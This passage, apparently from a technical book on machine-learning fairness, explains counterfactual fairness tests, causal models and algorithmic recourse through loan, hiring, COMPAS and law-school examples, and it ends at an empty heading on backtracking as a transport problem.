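PreCoF changes one feature at a time, so it can overlook a combination of features that together act as a proxy. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity*, judge the whole counterfactual at once. Their measure, Counterfactual Flips, works as follows:

1. Train the classifier under test without the protected attribute.
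2. Train a second classifier to predict the protected attribute, say gender, from the same features.
3. Take the people whom the first classifier refuses and whose gender the second predicts correctly.
4. Generate up to 100 counterfactuals for each of them that the first classifier approves.
5. Find the share of these that the second classifier assigns to the other gender. This is the person's flip rate.
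6. Average the flip rates for refused women and for refused men, and compare them.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness Setting* (2023), by the same researchers, gives the example of Anna, a young researcher who has had a permanent contract for two months. Her bank refuses her a loan. A generator adjusts her contract length, income and transactions until the bank's system approves. If the second classifier predicts that the original Anna is a woman but that the approved version is a man, the researchers conclude that the decision is biased.

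The table gives results for three classifiers on the Adult data. The last two, FairC and LFERM, were trained with methods meant to reduce unfairness. The columns show average flip rates with 10 and with 100 counterfactuals per person.

| Classifier | Refused women, 10 | Refused women, 100 | Refused men, 10 | Refused men, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 64.8% | 79.5% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| FairC | 17.9% | 27.3% | 58.8% | 56.7% |
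| LFERM | 31.8% | 57.5% | 31.5% | 25.0% |

With XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, approved versions of refused women usually look like men, while approved versions of refused men seldom look like women. FairC reverses the pattern, which is easy to miss because Cornacchia and colleagues report only the size of the gap between the groups, not its direction. For LFERM, the gap is almost zero with 10 counterfactuals per person but large with 100. The researchers suspect that the larger sets include counterfactuals further from the original person, and that the extra distance raises the flip rate.

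The gap also depends on the generator. For a classifier trained by adversarial debiasing, it was 8 points when a genetic algorithm invented the counterfactuals but 54 points when the generator chose them from real people in the data. The second classifier also has to predict gender accurately. On a set of German credit records, the version used for the main results was right 69% of the time, no better than guessing "man" for everyone, since 69% of the people in those records are men. On the Adult data, it was right 85% of the time.

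Even when every part of the method works well, a high flip rate is weaker evidence of discrimination than Anna's story suggests. Men make up about 85% of the high earners in the Adult data, as calculated from the group shares the researchers publish. Making someone's profile look more like a high earner's will therefore tend to make it look more like a man's, even for a classifier that predicts income perfectly. In Anna's case the changes were a longer contract and a higher income, and a lender could defend relying on both. The test shows that the features the classifier rewards are more common among men, but it doesn't show whether rewarding them is acceptable, which was also a separate question for work experience and hair length.

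This may also explain why flip rates can disagree with other measures. The researchers made a second version of the Adult data without the features most closely correlated with gender, age, race and marital status. A neural network trained on it approved qualified men and qualified women at rates only 1.7 points apart, the smallest gap among the ten classifiers they tried. Yet its flip rates for refused women and refused men differed by 92 points, the largest gap. They conclude that flips expose discrimination that comparing approval rates conceals. It is at least as likely that the gap in approval rates measures the classifier's errors about qualified people, while the gap in flip rates measures how closely its standard of success resembles a typical man.

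### Swapping the attribute directly

An auditor who only wants to know whether a classifier uses a protected attribute can skip the search and just change that attribute. Goethals and colleagues count how many refused people would get a favourable decision if only the attribute changed. On the Adult data, the model would have predicted a high income for 13 more women had they been men, and for one more man had he been a woman. On law-school data, a model predicted that 45 people would fail the bar exam but would have predicted a pass had they been white. The opposite was true of three people.

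These counts have the same asymmetry as nearest counterfactuals, since a swap doesn't change proxies. Direct use of the attribute and the effect of proxies can even favour different groups. In a dataset on pupils' performance, swapping gender raised the model's prediction to above average for three boys and no girls. This suggests bias against boys, but the same model gave a favourable prediction to 61.0% of boys and 56.6% of girls, although the girls had better grades on average. When Goethals and colleagues removed gender from the features, the gap widened from 4.3 percentage points to 11.5. More of the girls attended the school with lower average grades, and the model could no longer offset this by taking their gender into account.

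Auditors can swap an attribute only if it is recorded. CVs written in ordinary prose may have no such entry, so when a language model screens them, auditors change the applicant's name instead and keep the rest of the text. A name can also suggest age or social class, which makes a changed decision harder to interpret.

The most recent large test of this kind on tabular data, from August 2026, changes several attributes together. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) trained a logistic regression on the Adult data to stand in for a hiring system. An income above $50,000 counted as a decision to advance the candidate, and the features included sex, race and whether the person was over forty. For each of the 14,653 people in the test set, Barach reset these three attributes to a "privileged baseline", kept education, working hours and type of employer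 fixed, and scored the person again. The decision flipped for 8.0% of them. Barach classes 0.90% of the test set, about 130 people, as harmed, meaning that the model rejected them but would have advanced them at the baseline.

By subtraction, the other 7.1% flipped in the opposite direction, meaning that the model advanced them as they were but would have rejected them at the baseline. Sex and race are very unlikely to be the reason, since the model scored women and non-white people lower on average. That leaves age. Barach treats people over forty as disadvantaged because US law protects them from age discrimination, but in these data being over forty seems to have raised a person's score. Men scored 7.5 points higher on average than they would have at the baseline, which fits this reading. In the study's second test, on COMPAS, only race was reset. There, 2.7% of decisions flipped, and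 nearly all of those flips (2.65% of decisions) were harmful.

Resetting attributes together can therefore hide discrimination. If a fifty-year-old woman loses points for her sex and gains as many for her age, the combined reset leaves her score unchanged, though changing her sex alone might have reversed her rejection. The 0.90% is probably an undercount of the people the model rejected because of their sex or race. An auditor can avoid the problem by resetting each attribute separately as well as together.

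Barach also reports that the size of the score change identifies flipped decisions with an area under the ROC curve of 0.963, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The two scores used to calculate the change already show whether the decision flipped, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The size of the change is more useful for deciding which cases a human should review first. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes would find 55% of the harmed candidates, against 6% for a review that picks people by group.

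Finally, Barach replaced every flipped decision with its counterfactual. The rate at which the model advanced women rose from 7.8% to 44.9% of the men's rate, still well below the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. Barach attributes the remaining gap to proxies such as education and working hours, which the audit holds fixed, and recommends human review over automatic correction. The flip counts are another reason for caution. Most of the replaced decisions had been favourable, so the correction would have cut the share of all candidates who advanced from 12.8% to about 6.6%. Much of the gain in equality would therefore have come from rejecting people the model had accepted.

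## Counterfactuals computed from a causal model

When Barach's audit changed a candidate's sex, it left education and working hours as they were. To work out whether those would have been different too, an auditor needs an account of how sex affects them. A structural causal model supplies one. It has three parts: the observable variables, background factors that none of those variables cause, and an equation for each observable variable that computes it from its direct causes and its background factors. Here is an invented model of people applying for a loan:

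A = Uₐ
E = 10 − 3A + Uₑ
I = 20 + 2E − 4A + Uᵢ

A is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, E is years of work experience, and I is income in thousands of pounds. The three U terms are independent background factors, and Uₑ and Uᵢ average zero. The model's graph has arrows from A to E, from A to I and from E to I. Women in this economy have three years less experience than men on average, and earn £4,000 less than men with the same experience.

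An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value, whereas conditioning on that value selects the people who have it. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, and Uₑ is −3 for a quarter of each group, 0 for half and 3 for the remaining quarter. Then 50 men and 25 women have exactly ten years of experience, so women make up a third of the people with that value, and these 75 people earn £38,667 on average. If an intervention gave all 200 people ten years of experience, half of them would be women and the average would be £38,000. The proportion of women differs because men are more likely to have ten years of experience, but the intervention gives it to everyone. De Lara and colleagues derive the same discrepancy algebraically for a model with this graph.

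### One applicant in three steps

A bank lends to anyone who earns at least £50,000 and does not ask about sex. It refuses a woman with ten years of experience and an income of £42,000. Pearl's method finds what her record would have been had she been a man:

1. **Abduction.** Infer her background factors from her record. Her experience gives 10 = 10 − 3 + Uₑ, so Uₑ = 3. Her income gives 42 = 20 + 20 − 4 + Uᵢ, so Uᵢ = 6.
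2. **Action.** Replace the equation for A with A = 0.
3. **Prediction.** Recompute the rest with the same background factors. E = 10 + 3 = 13, and I = 20 + 26 + 6 = 52.

As a man, she would have had 13 years of experience and an income of £52,000, and the bank would have lent to her. Her sex therefore accounts for £10,000 of income. Neither an attribute swap nor her nearest counterfactual instance would show this.

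Abduction makes the answer specific to her. The average man in this model earns £40,000, less than she already earns. She has more experience than most women and earns more than her experience predicts, and the counterfactual keeps both advantages. In models where a record does not determine the background factors exactly, abduction yields a probability distribution over them, and the counterfactual is also a distribution.

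### The criterion and a way to satisfy it

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and protected attribute a,

P( Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a )

for every prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. The arrow marks an intervention. Both sides condition on the same actual record, so the definition compares the woman with herself as a man, and not with some man who has her record.

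An attribute swap and a test of counterfactual fairness can give different results. Suppose a man and a woman each have ten years of experience, which gives him Uₑ = 0 and her Uₑ = 3. A lender that scored people on Uₑ would rate her above him. That lender is counterfactually fair, because her Uₑ would have been the same had she been a man, but an attribute swap would show a difference in treatment.

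An insurer that charges more for red cars can treat a group unfairly without using group membership. Let X = A + U and Y = U, where A is 1 for drivers in the group that likes red cars and 0 for others, U is aggressive driving, X is a driver's taste for red cars and Y is the accident rate. If half the drivers belong to the group and U is independent of A with a variance of 1, the best linear prediction from X alone has a slope of 0.8. It therefore predicts an accident rate 0.8 units higher for members of the group than for equally aggressive drivers outside it. The best prediction from X and A together is X − A, which equals U and is counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues prove more generally that deleting race from a fair formula makes it unfair. A test that changes A but keeps X fixed would pass the unfair formula and fail the fair one. However, whether including A removes its effect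 depends on the causal graph. In their policing example, race affects where people live and heavier policing there raises arrests, so a regression on neighbourhood and race together still depends on race.

A more general method is to predict only from non-descendants of the protected attribute A, the variables that no chain of arrows from A reaches. Kusner and colleagues show that any such predictor is counterfactually fair. An intervention on A changes only A and its descendants, so a non-descendant keeps the same distribution whatever value A takes, and so does any function of non-descendants. In the loan model, experience and income are both descendants of sex, so the predictor can use only Uₑ and Uᵢ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the fair insurer uses X, a descendant of race whose dependence on race cancels out.

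Counterfactual fairness doesn't require accuracy, so even a lender that refuses everyone satisfies it. If prejudiced employers turn women down and some of those women default as a result, a perfect forecast of default depends on sex. A lender that uses this forecast violates counterfactual fairness, even though the forecast satisfies equalized odds.

Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption:

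- **Level 1** uses only recorded features that are non-descendants. It needs little causal knowledge, but few features qualify when the attribute is race or sex.
- **Level 2** postulates hidden variables that influence the recorded features with some randomness, and predicts from an estimate of them.
- **Level 3** postulates deterministic equations, for example with additive error terms as in the loan model, so that one can calculate the error terms from the record.

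### Predicting law-school grades

Kusner and colleagues tried Levels 2 and 3 on the full set of law-school records behind the five students discussed earlier: 21,790 students at 163 US schools. The task was to predict the first-year average (FYA) while treating race and sex as protected. They believed that both attributes affect GPA and LSAT, so Level 1 left them with no features. For Level 2 they assumed a hidden variable K, which they called knowledge:

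K ~ Normal(0, 1)
GPA ~ Normal(b₁ + k₁K + r₁R + s₁S, σ)
LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + k₂K + r₂R + s₂S))
FYA ~ Normal(k₃K + r₃R + s₃S, 1)

R is race, S is sex, and the lower-case letters and σ are numbers to estimate from the data. The researchers inferred each student's K and predicted FYA from K alone, in a model they named Fair K. For Level 3, they predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex, subtracted these predictions from the actual scores, and used the differences to predict FYA in a model they named Fair Add. The table compares both with two ordinary models by root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical size of a prediction error.

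| Model | Predicts from | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Unexplained parts of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fairness requirement therefore raised the error by 5% to 6% over that of the full model. The comparison leaves out the error from predicting the same grade for everybody, so one can't tell how much of the useful information the fair models keep, even though the increase looks small.

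The researchers then tested the two ordinary models for counterfactual fairness. They assumed the Level 2 equations were true, generated data for students with their actual race and sex and again with race or sex altered, and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted both models' predictions, though the unaware model's shifted somewhat less than the full model's. Changing sex made little difference to either, because sex had only a weak influence on GPA and LSAT in the fitted equations.

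Fair K passes such a test by construction, since the test assumes the equations that produced it. Kusner and colleagues anticipate this criticism, replying that researchers routinely assess causal methods on data from a model they assume to be correct. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it does not show that the equations describe real law students. K is independent of race by assumption, so the model attributes the whole average gap in scores between races to the effect of race. "Knowledge" is a name for whatever the scores share after accounting for race and sex. A second study, of 38,609 police stops of men in New York, used a hidden variable called "Criminality", also assumed to be independent of race. The researchers said they were not claiming a solid theoretical basis for it.

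Some of Fair K's loss of accuracy now looks avoidable. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) describes a way to adjust an existing model's predictions using an estimate of the same hidden variable, ability. Fair K had an error of 1.086 on data limited to black and white students, while the adjusted model had an error of 1.054. Another method, WFR, was about as accurate at 1.052 but scored 0.088 on the paper's measure of unfairness, compared with 0.009 for the adjusted model. The fairness guarantee still depends on the causal model, because bias can persist if the estimate of ability is still related to race.

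### What data cannot settle

Kusner and colleagues concede that nobody can fully test structural equations, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, gives a very short demonstration. Adapted to the loan model, it takes two lines:

Model 1: E = 10 − 3A + Uₑ
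Model 2: E = 10 − 3A + (1 − 2A)Uₑ

The models differ only for women, where Model 2 subtracts Uₑ and Model 1 adds it. Since Uₑ is as likely to be 3 as −3, women's experience has the same distribution in both models, so we could not tell them apart from any set of records. An experiment that somehow assigned sex at random would not help either, because it would show each person as a man or as a woman but never as both.

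The bank's decision about the refused woman changes with her sex in Model 1 but not in Model 2. Her ten years of experience imply Uₑ = 3 in Model 1 and Uₑ = −3 in Model 2. As a man, she would have had 13 years of experience and £52,000 in Model 1, but seven years and £40,000 in Model 2. De Lara's original example concerns a patient, Alice, whose health score is 5 after a dose of 4 units. His two models imply that a dose of 6 would have given her a score of about 6.9 or about 12.6.

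Model 1 preserves ranks, so a woman with more experience than most women becomes a man with more experience than most men. Model 2 reverses the ranks. De Lara points out that every model with additive noise preserves ranks, so researchers who choose one for convenience also choose their individual counterfactuals, usually without discussing that choice. He considers rank preservation a legitimate choice. It is easier to believe than a complete reversal, but many possibilities lie in between. For example, a woman's success in a mostly female profession may be weak evidence of the career she would have had as a man.

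A weaker criterion requires only that the overall rate of favourable decisions be the same whether everyone's sex is set to male or female. Kusner and colleagues object that this would allow strong discrimination against half the population and in favour of the other half. Suppose an ideal experiment found that half of men and half of women win promotion. Sex might have made no difference to anyone, or it might have determined every decision, with half the people promoted only if male and the other half only if female. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) includes a proof that observation and experiment together can fail to settle such a question even with only two yes-or-no variables.

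Recent theorems guarantee a unique answer under added assumptions. The most common assumptions, according to the review of earlier work in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025), are restrictions on the equations such as monotonicity, which requires each variable to increase with its background factor. *CAFE* (2026) proves that if the graph is known and the noise is additive, under mild conditions all models that fit the data give the same counterfactual for a given person. Their equations can differ only by constants, which cancel. For example, if Model 1 is rewritten as E = 5 − 3A + Uₑ, with Uₑ now averaging 5, the refused woman has Uₑ = 8 and would still have 13 years of experience as a man.

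Monotonicity was long hard to define for outcomes with many dimensions, such as images. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, extend monotonicity to these outcomes and show when it produces a single rank-preserving answer. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) examines what other conditions are needed without monotonicity.

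These results clarify what an analyst has to assume, but not whether the assumption is true. Data can sometimes refute additive noise. For example, no equation of Model 1's form would fit if women's experience varied more widely than men's. But a good fit doesn't confirm rank preservation, because a rank-reversing model fits just as well. De Lara therefore proposes that the analyst first estimate from data how each variable is distributed given its causes, and then separately choose how a person's rank in one world relates to their rank in another. Trying a different choice requires no new estimation, so an auditor can easily check whether a finding of discrimination depends on that choice.

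### Bounds instead of a single answer

An auditor can also report a range instead of choosing one model. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, developed a method for doing this with categorical data. It represents each hidden factor as a variable with a limited number of states, which they prove loses no generality. It then repeatedly samples equations and probabilities that fit the records and computes the counterfactual from each sample. The reported range is the middle 95% of the results. This range reflects both the limited data and the ambiguity between models, but it also depends on how the method weights the models it samples, so the true value can lie outside it.

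They applied it to COMPAS scores, which rate defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and counted scores above 5 as high. If women charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior offences had been men, their chance of a high score would have been between 8 and 47 percentage points higher. For women charged with a felony who had more than two priors, it would have been between 2 and 41 points lower. Both intervals exclude zero, so they indicate the direction of the effect, but its size remains very uncertain. For the other two combinations of charge and record, even the direction is uncertain.

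The result for race is precise for a different reason. The researchers derived their graph partly from the data and partly from their own judgement, and it contains no causal path from race to the score. The counterfactual effect of race is exactly zero by construction, so COMPAS satisfies the criterion of Kusner and colleagues. Yet African-American defendants were 25 points more likely than others to get a high score. Rho and colleagues attribute the gap to a "spurious" effect, which runs through common causes of race and the score, such as the area where someone lives. They argue that this effect should still count as unfair.

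### Permitting some routes

A lender might find it acceptable for sex to affect its decisions through experience, but not through unequal pay for the same experience. Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness allow for this distinction. In the loan model, one changes the refused woman's sex, holds her experience at the actual ten years and recomputes only her income, which comes to 20 + 20 + 6 = 46, or £46,000. The bank would still refuse her at that income, so the decision passes the path-specific test although it fails the full one.

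Kusner and colleagues illustrate the idea with admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women tended to apply for courses with higher rejection rates. If one regards the choice of course as the applicant's own, its effect on admission is acceptable, and only a direct effect of sex would be discrimination. The judgement about which routes are acceptable does not come from the data, and it can decide the result. Rho and colleagues estimate the effect on COMPAS scores of being over 30 instead of under 30. If only the direct route counts as unfair, their interval runs from −0.4 to 9.8 points, which includes zero and so gives an auditor no clear finding. If the unfair route is the one through prior offences, the interval runs from 5 to 24 points, which is a clear effect.

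### Satisfying several models at once

When experts disagree about the causal model, a developer can try to satisfy all of them. Russell, Kusner and colleagues, in *When Worlds Collide* (2017), explain why exact fairness is too much to ask. Under the two models above, a fair lender would have to treat the refused woman's actual record, the man with 13 years and £52,000, and the man with seven years and £40,000 identically. Every further model adds more records to match, until only a lender that gives everyone the same answer remains. They therefore allow a small discrepancy ε:

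| f(x(A←a), a) − f(x(A←a′), a′) | ≤ ε

Here f is the prediction and x(A←a′) is the person's features after the intervention. Where a causal model gives a distribution of counterfactuals, the inequality must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. In training, the developer adds a penalty for each causal model to the usual prediction error. Each penalty is the average amount by which the discrepancy exceeds ε. The developer then picks the smallest weight on the penalties that achieves the required fairness.

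In the experiments, "achieves" meant that the inequality held for 95% of individuals. On the law-school data, with the additive and knowledge models as candidates, the prediction error grew as ε shrank. On COMPAS, predictors under strict settings of δ clearly beat a constant predictor and approached the accuracy of an unconstrained classifier as ε rose. The finished predictor works without anyone's hidden variables, so it is easier to use than Fair K. Russell and colleagues advise against averaging the fair predictors from different models, because the average might be unfair under every model.

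More recent work addresses uncertainty about the causal graph. The theorem in *CAFE* gives one answer per graph, so uncertainty about the graph produces a range of possible outcomes for each person. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) summarises an audit with two rates, the share of unfavourable decisions that become favourable in the counterfactual and the share of favourable decisions that become unfavourable.

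A NeurIPS reviewer of *When Worlds Collide* objected that the method still needs a finite list of candidate models and that the paper does not explain where to get one. In the COMPAS studies, for example, both models that Russell and colleagues considered have arrows from race to the score, the type of crime and the number of prior offences. The graph that Rho and colleagues used for the same records has none of these arrows, so a developer who relied on either group's list would have left out the other's model.

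## The objection that nearest counterfactuals lack causal grounding

Finding a nearest counterfactual instance requires only a classifier and a distance, whereas causal counterfactuals depend on equations that nobody can fully check. Critics argue that the search for a nearest instance still relies on a causal assumption, usually a false one, that any feature can change while all the others stay the same. Wachter and colleagues include this assumption in their definition of a counterfactual explanation, which gives the score a person would have received if some features had been different "and all other variables had remained constant".

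The objection is that people who act on an explanation may not end up with the features the search found, because changing one feature often changes others. The search may also return a combination of features that no real person could have.

### A raise that also increases savings

Both problems appear in the case of the loan applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in her account, at a bank that requires salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000. Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the feature's range in the data. With that distance, the nearest counterfactual instance is the same applicant with $5,000 more in her account. They then suppose that people like her save 30% of their salary:

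balance = 0.3 × salary + U

U is a background factor that covers everything else affecting the balance. For this applicant it is 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500. A $10,000 raise would increase her balance by $3,000, so 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000 and the bank would approve the loan. Karimi and colleagues count only the changes she has to make herself, and by that measure the raise requires about half as much change as saving another $5,000. A search that treats the features as independent can't find this option, because it leaves her balance at $25,000 after the raise and her total at only $210,000.

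A nearest counterfactual can be very unusual, as it is in this example. In Karimi and colleagues' simulated data, U averages zero and has a standard deviation of $2,500. The applicant's U is $2,500, so she saves somewhat more than is usual for her salary. To have $30,000 on the same salary, she would need a U of $7,500, three standard deviations above average. Only about one person in 740 at her salary has at least that much. After the raise, her U is still $2,500, so she is as typical of her new salary as she was of the old one.

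### When the advice is certain to work

Karimi and colleagues prove a proposition about people who follow a nearest counterfactual literally, changing exactly the features that differ and by exactly the amounts shown. Such a person will in general end up with the counterfactual's features, and so with the favourable decision, if and only if the changed features have no descendants. The proof compares each feature before and after the action. In a model with additive noise, the new value of feature i is

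xᵢ + δᵢ, if the person changed it
xᵢ + fᵢ(new values of its causes) − fᵢ(old values of its causes), if not

Here xᵢ is the old value, δᵢ the recommended change and fᵢ the part of the feature's equation that depends on its causes. If the changed features have no descendants, the causes of every other feature keep their old values and the two fᵢ terms cancel. Otherwise, the terms generally do not cancel, and the person's resulting features differ from those in the nearest counterfactual.

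The applicant's balance has no descendants in this model, so saving $5,000 is certain to work, even though it isn't the least demanding option. Her salary does have a descendant, which is her balance. Suppose the bank used a distance that made salary the feature to change, and told her to earn $25,000 more. Her balance would also rise, to $32,500, and her total would be $262,500, which is $37,500 more than she needs. She would get the loan without ending up at the counterfactual, but would have done much more than necessary.

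If the side effects are harmful, a person can follow the advice and still fail. Karimi and colleagues give the example of an agricultural team that moves a rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual explanation links higher ground to a better predicted yield. If the air cools by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, the prediction may not improve at all. The team could offset the cooling by building a heated greenhouse, but the distance doesn't include the extra effort this takes.

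### Searching over actions

Karimi and colleagues therefore propose to search for the cheapest action instead of the nearest set of features:

minimise cost(A; x)  subject to  h(x_A) ≠ h(x),  x_A ∈ P  and  A ∈ F

A is a set of interventions, and x_A is the features the person would have after them, computed by abduction, action and prediction in a structural causal model. As before, h is the decision and P is the set of plausible cases. F is the set of actions open to the person. If F includes acting on the nearest counterfactual, the solution can never cost more than doing so, because the search includes that action.

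This formulation also distinguishes features a person can act on from features that change only in response to other features. Nobody can set their own credit score, but it may rise when their savings do. An action can also add to a mechanism without replacing it. For example, the applicant could borrow $5,000 from her family and keep saving 30% of her salary.

Karimi and colleagues tested the method on German credit records with four features: gender, age, amount borrowed and repayment period. They kept gender fixed, let age only increase, and let the repayment period change only as a consequence of other changes. One applicant was a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months. His nearest counterfactual was six years older. The minimal intervention was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period to 22 months. The researchers calculated that this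 took 42% less effort than waiting six years. That figure implies that waiting a year counts as the same effort as borrowing about $320 less. This rate comes from the ranges of the two features, not from any preference the applicant stated.

For 50 people with unfavourable decisions, recommendations from the earlier methods required on average 39% more effort than minimal interventions when the classifier was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. Minimal interventions by definition can't require more effort, so the experiment's contribution is the size of the gap. The size depends on the causal equations, which the researchers fitted by linear regression on a graph they had assumed. The regression correctly estimates how borrowing less affects the repayment period only if the graph is right and no unrecorded factor influences both the loan and the repayment period.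 Nobody acted on the recommendations, so the experiment can't show whether they would have worked.

### Actions that change several features

A causal model of the features may still leave out how people change them. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, examine explanations that single out a few features, including the notices that US lenders must send to people they refuse. They find four hidden assumptions:

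- A change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do.
- The distribution of the training data is enough to put different features on a common scale.
- The features matter only for this decision and not for the rest of the person's life.
- The model is stable over time, has only two outcomes and is monotonic, so that more of a good thing never hurts.

Their main example of the first assumption involves income and length of employment. To put numbers on it, suppose a lender adds income in thousands of dollars to ten times the years in the current job, and requires a total of at least 60. An applicant who earns $45,000 and has been in her job for a year has 55. The lender could tell her that she needs $5,000 more income or another six months of employment. If she moves to a job that pays $50,000, her years of employment drop to zero and her total falls to 50. If she stays for three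 months and gets a $2,500 raise, she reaches 60 without meeting either condition.

Changing jobs is a single action that affects two features, and Karimi and colleagues leave actions of this type for later work. Under Wachter and colleagues' idea of a contract, the lender promises to approve anyone who meets the terms of their explanation, which would protect the applicant who changed jobs. But the lender would then be lending to someone its own classifier rates worse than before, and a lender that expects this will probably write narrower terms.

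### Advice without the true equations

Minimal interventions depend on the causal model being right. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that unless the changed features have no descendants, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without knowing the true structural equations, whatever the amount and type of data. This is because different equations can fit all possible observations and experiments equally well, a point De Lara also makes about individual counterfactuals.

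In the loan example, suppose the sign of U reverses for salaries above $80,000, so that a person who saves unusually much on a low salary would save unusually little on a high one. No data could reveal the reversal, because U is as likely to be positive as negative. After a raise to $85,000, the applicant would have 25,500 − 2,500 = $23,000 in her account. Her total would be 85,000 + 5 × 23,000 = $200,000, the same as before the raise. Saving another $5,000 works under both equations, so the raise is the riskier recommendation, even though it is the easier change.

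The researchers offer two ways to give advice despite this uncertainty. One assumes additive Gaussian noise but averages over the many equations that could fit the data. This gives a distribution of results for each action, and the method picks the cheapest action that satisfies

E[h(x_A)] ≥ 0.5 + γ √Var[h(x_A)]

Here h is the classifier's score, with approval at 0.5, and a larger γ requires a larger safety margin when the results are uncertain. This method would miss the reversed-sign equation, because the assumption of additive noise rules it out. The other method assumes nothing about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant, so it does not show what would happen to her in particular.

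In experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic loan data, methods that relied on a single fitted model often recommended actions that failed or took more effort than necessary. Averaging over similar people worked better when the noise was not additive. Both new methods still require the causal graph.

### Staying close to real cases

Another response is to keep the nearest-instance search but restrict it to realistic cases by requiring the counterfactual to lie where the data are dense. FACE requires this of the whole path to the counterfactual.

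These constraints are good at ruling out impossible cases, such as a grade-point average of 8.4. They can also bring the nearest counterfactual closer to the causal one. A density constraint might reject the applicant with $75,000 and $30,000 as too unusual and accept the one with $85,000 and $28,000.

But density describes which features occur together, not what happens when someone changes one of them. If the applicant's family gives her $5,000, the bank will approve her loan, however few people have her new combination of salary and balance. A strict density constraint would exclude that option. If two features are correlated only because they have a common cause, the constraint can also require a change that achieves nothing.

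### Keeping the laws and changing the background

Interventions have a realism problem too, since they override one of the mechanisms that normally produce the features. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gave the first general formal account of an alternative, the backtracking counterfactual, which keeps every mechanism unchanged and explains a different outcome by different background factors.

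*Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) illustrates the difference between interventional and backtracking counterfactuals with a factory in which one stop signal halts two production lines. Both lines have stopped, and the question is whether line B would have continued if line A had. An intervention keeps line A running but leaves the signal on, so line B still stops. On the backtracking reading, line A could have continued only if there had been no stop signal, so line B would have continued too.

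For the loan applicant, the background factors are her salary, which has no causes in the model, and U. Each of these changes would have brought her total to $225,000 while she followed the same saving rule:

| Change in background factors | Salary | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| U higher by $5,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |
| Salary higher by $10,000 | $85,000 | $28,000 |
| Salary higher by $5,000 and U by $2,500 | $80,000 | $29,000 |

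Infinitely many other combinations would do the same. To choose among them, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a "backtracking conditional", a probability distribution over alternative background factors given the actual ones. A common choice is a normal distribution centred on the actual factors, which makes small changes more probable than large ones. The explanation is then the most probable world in which the bank approves the loan.

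The result depends on how one scales the factors. If a dollar counts the same in salary and in U, the most probable change is $2,000 more salary and a U $4,000 higher. If one scales each factor by its spread in the simulated data (about $31,600 for salary and $2,500 for U), that change is nearly $9,800 more salary and a U about $120 higher. Backtracking therefore requires choosing a distance, as the nearest-instance search does, and it applies that distance to background factors that are often unobserved.

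Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider interventions right for recourse, where someone acts on the world, and backtracking promising for understanding or contesting a decision. They point out that the method of Wachter and colleagues neither intervenes nor backtracks, since it holds the remaining features at their actual values whatever the causal laws imply. Backtracking needs less causal knowledge than intervention because it uses only the overall relation between background factors and features, so two models with different causal arrows but the same overall relation give identical backtracking answers. Some questions have no backtracking answer. If everyone saved exactly 30% of their salary, no change in background factors could produce an applicant with a $75,000 salary and $30,000 in savings.

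De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, argue that letting every background factor vary is often too permissive. In their method, the modeller chooses a "scope", the set of factors that may differ. In the loan example, a scope containing only salary gives the $10,000 raise, and a scope containing only U gives the extra $5,000 in savings.

They tried this on the Adult data, treating a predicted high income as the favourable decision. Only the background factor for education could vary. On average across the people tested, the person had more education in 99.6% of the alternative worlds with a favourable decision, longer working hours in 76.6%, and a different occupation in 63.3%. Hours and occupation changed because education affects both in the fitted model. Restricting the scope therefore doesn't hold the other features fixed, whereas a nearest-instance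 search would.

The data do not determine how closely the alternative background should resemble the actual one. De Aguas and Jullum estimated how often a favourable alternative included at least a bachelor's degree. In 16 of 18 settings, the frequency could be anything from 0% to 100% when they kept the separate distributions of the actual and alternative worlds but dropped the assumption linking them. They recommend reporting results for a range of assumptions.

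*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) proposes holding protected attributes fixed and imagining different starting conditions. This avoids having to define an intervention on race, and it also changes the question. If an applicant is a woman in both the actual and the imagined world, comparing the two can show what she would have needed for approval, but not what she would have needed as a man.

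### Backtracking as a transport problem

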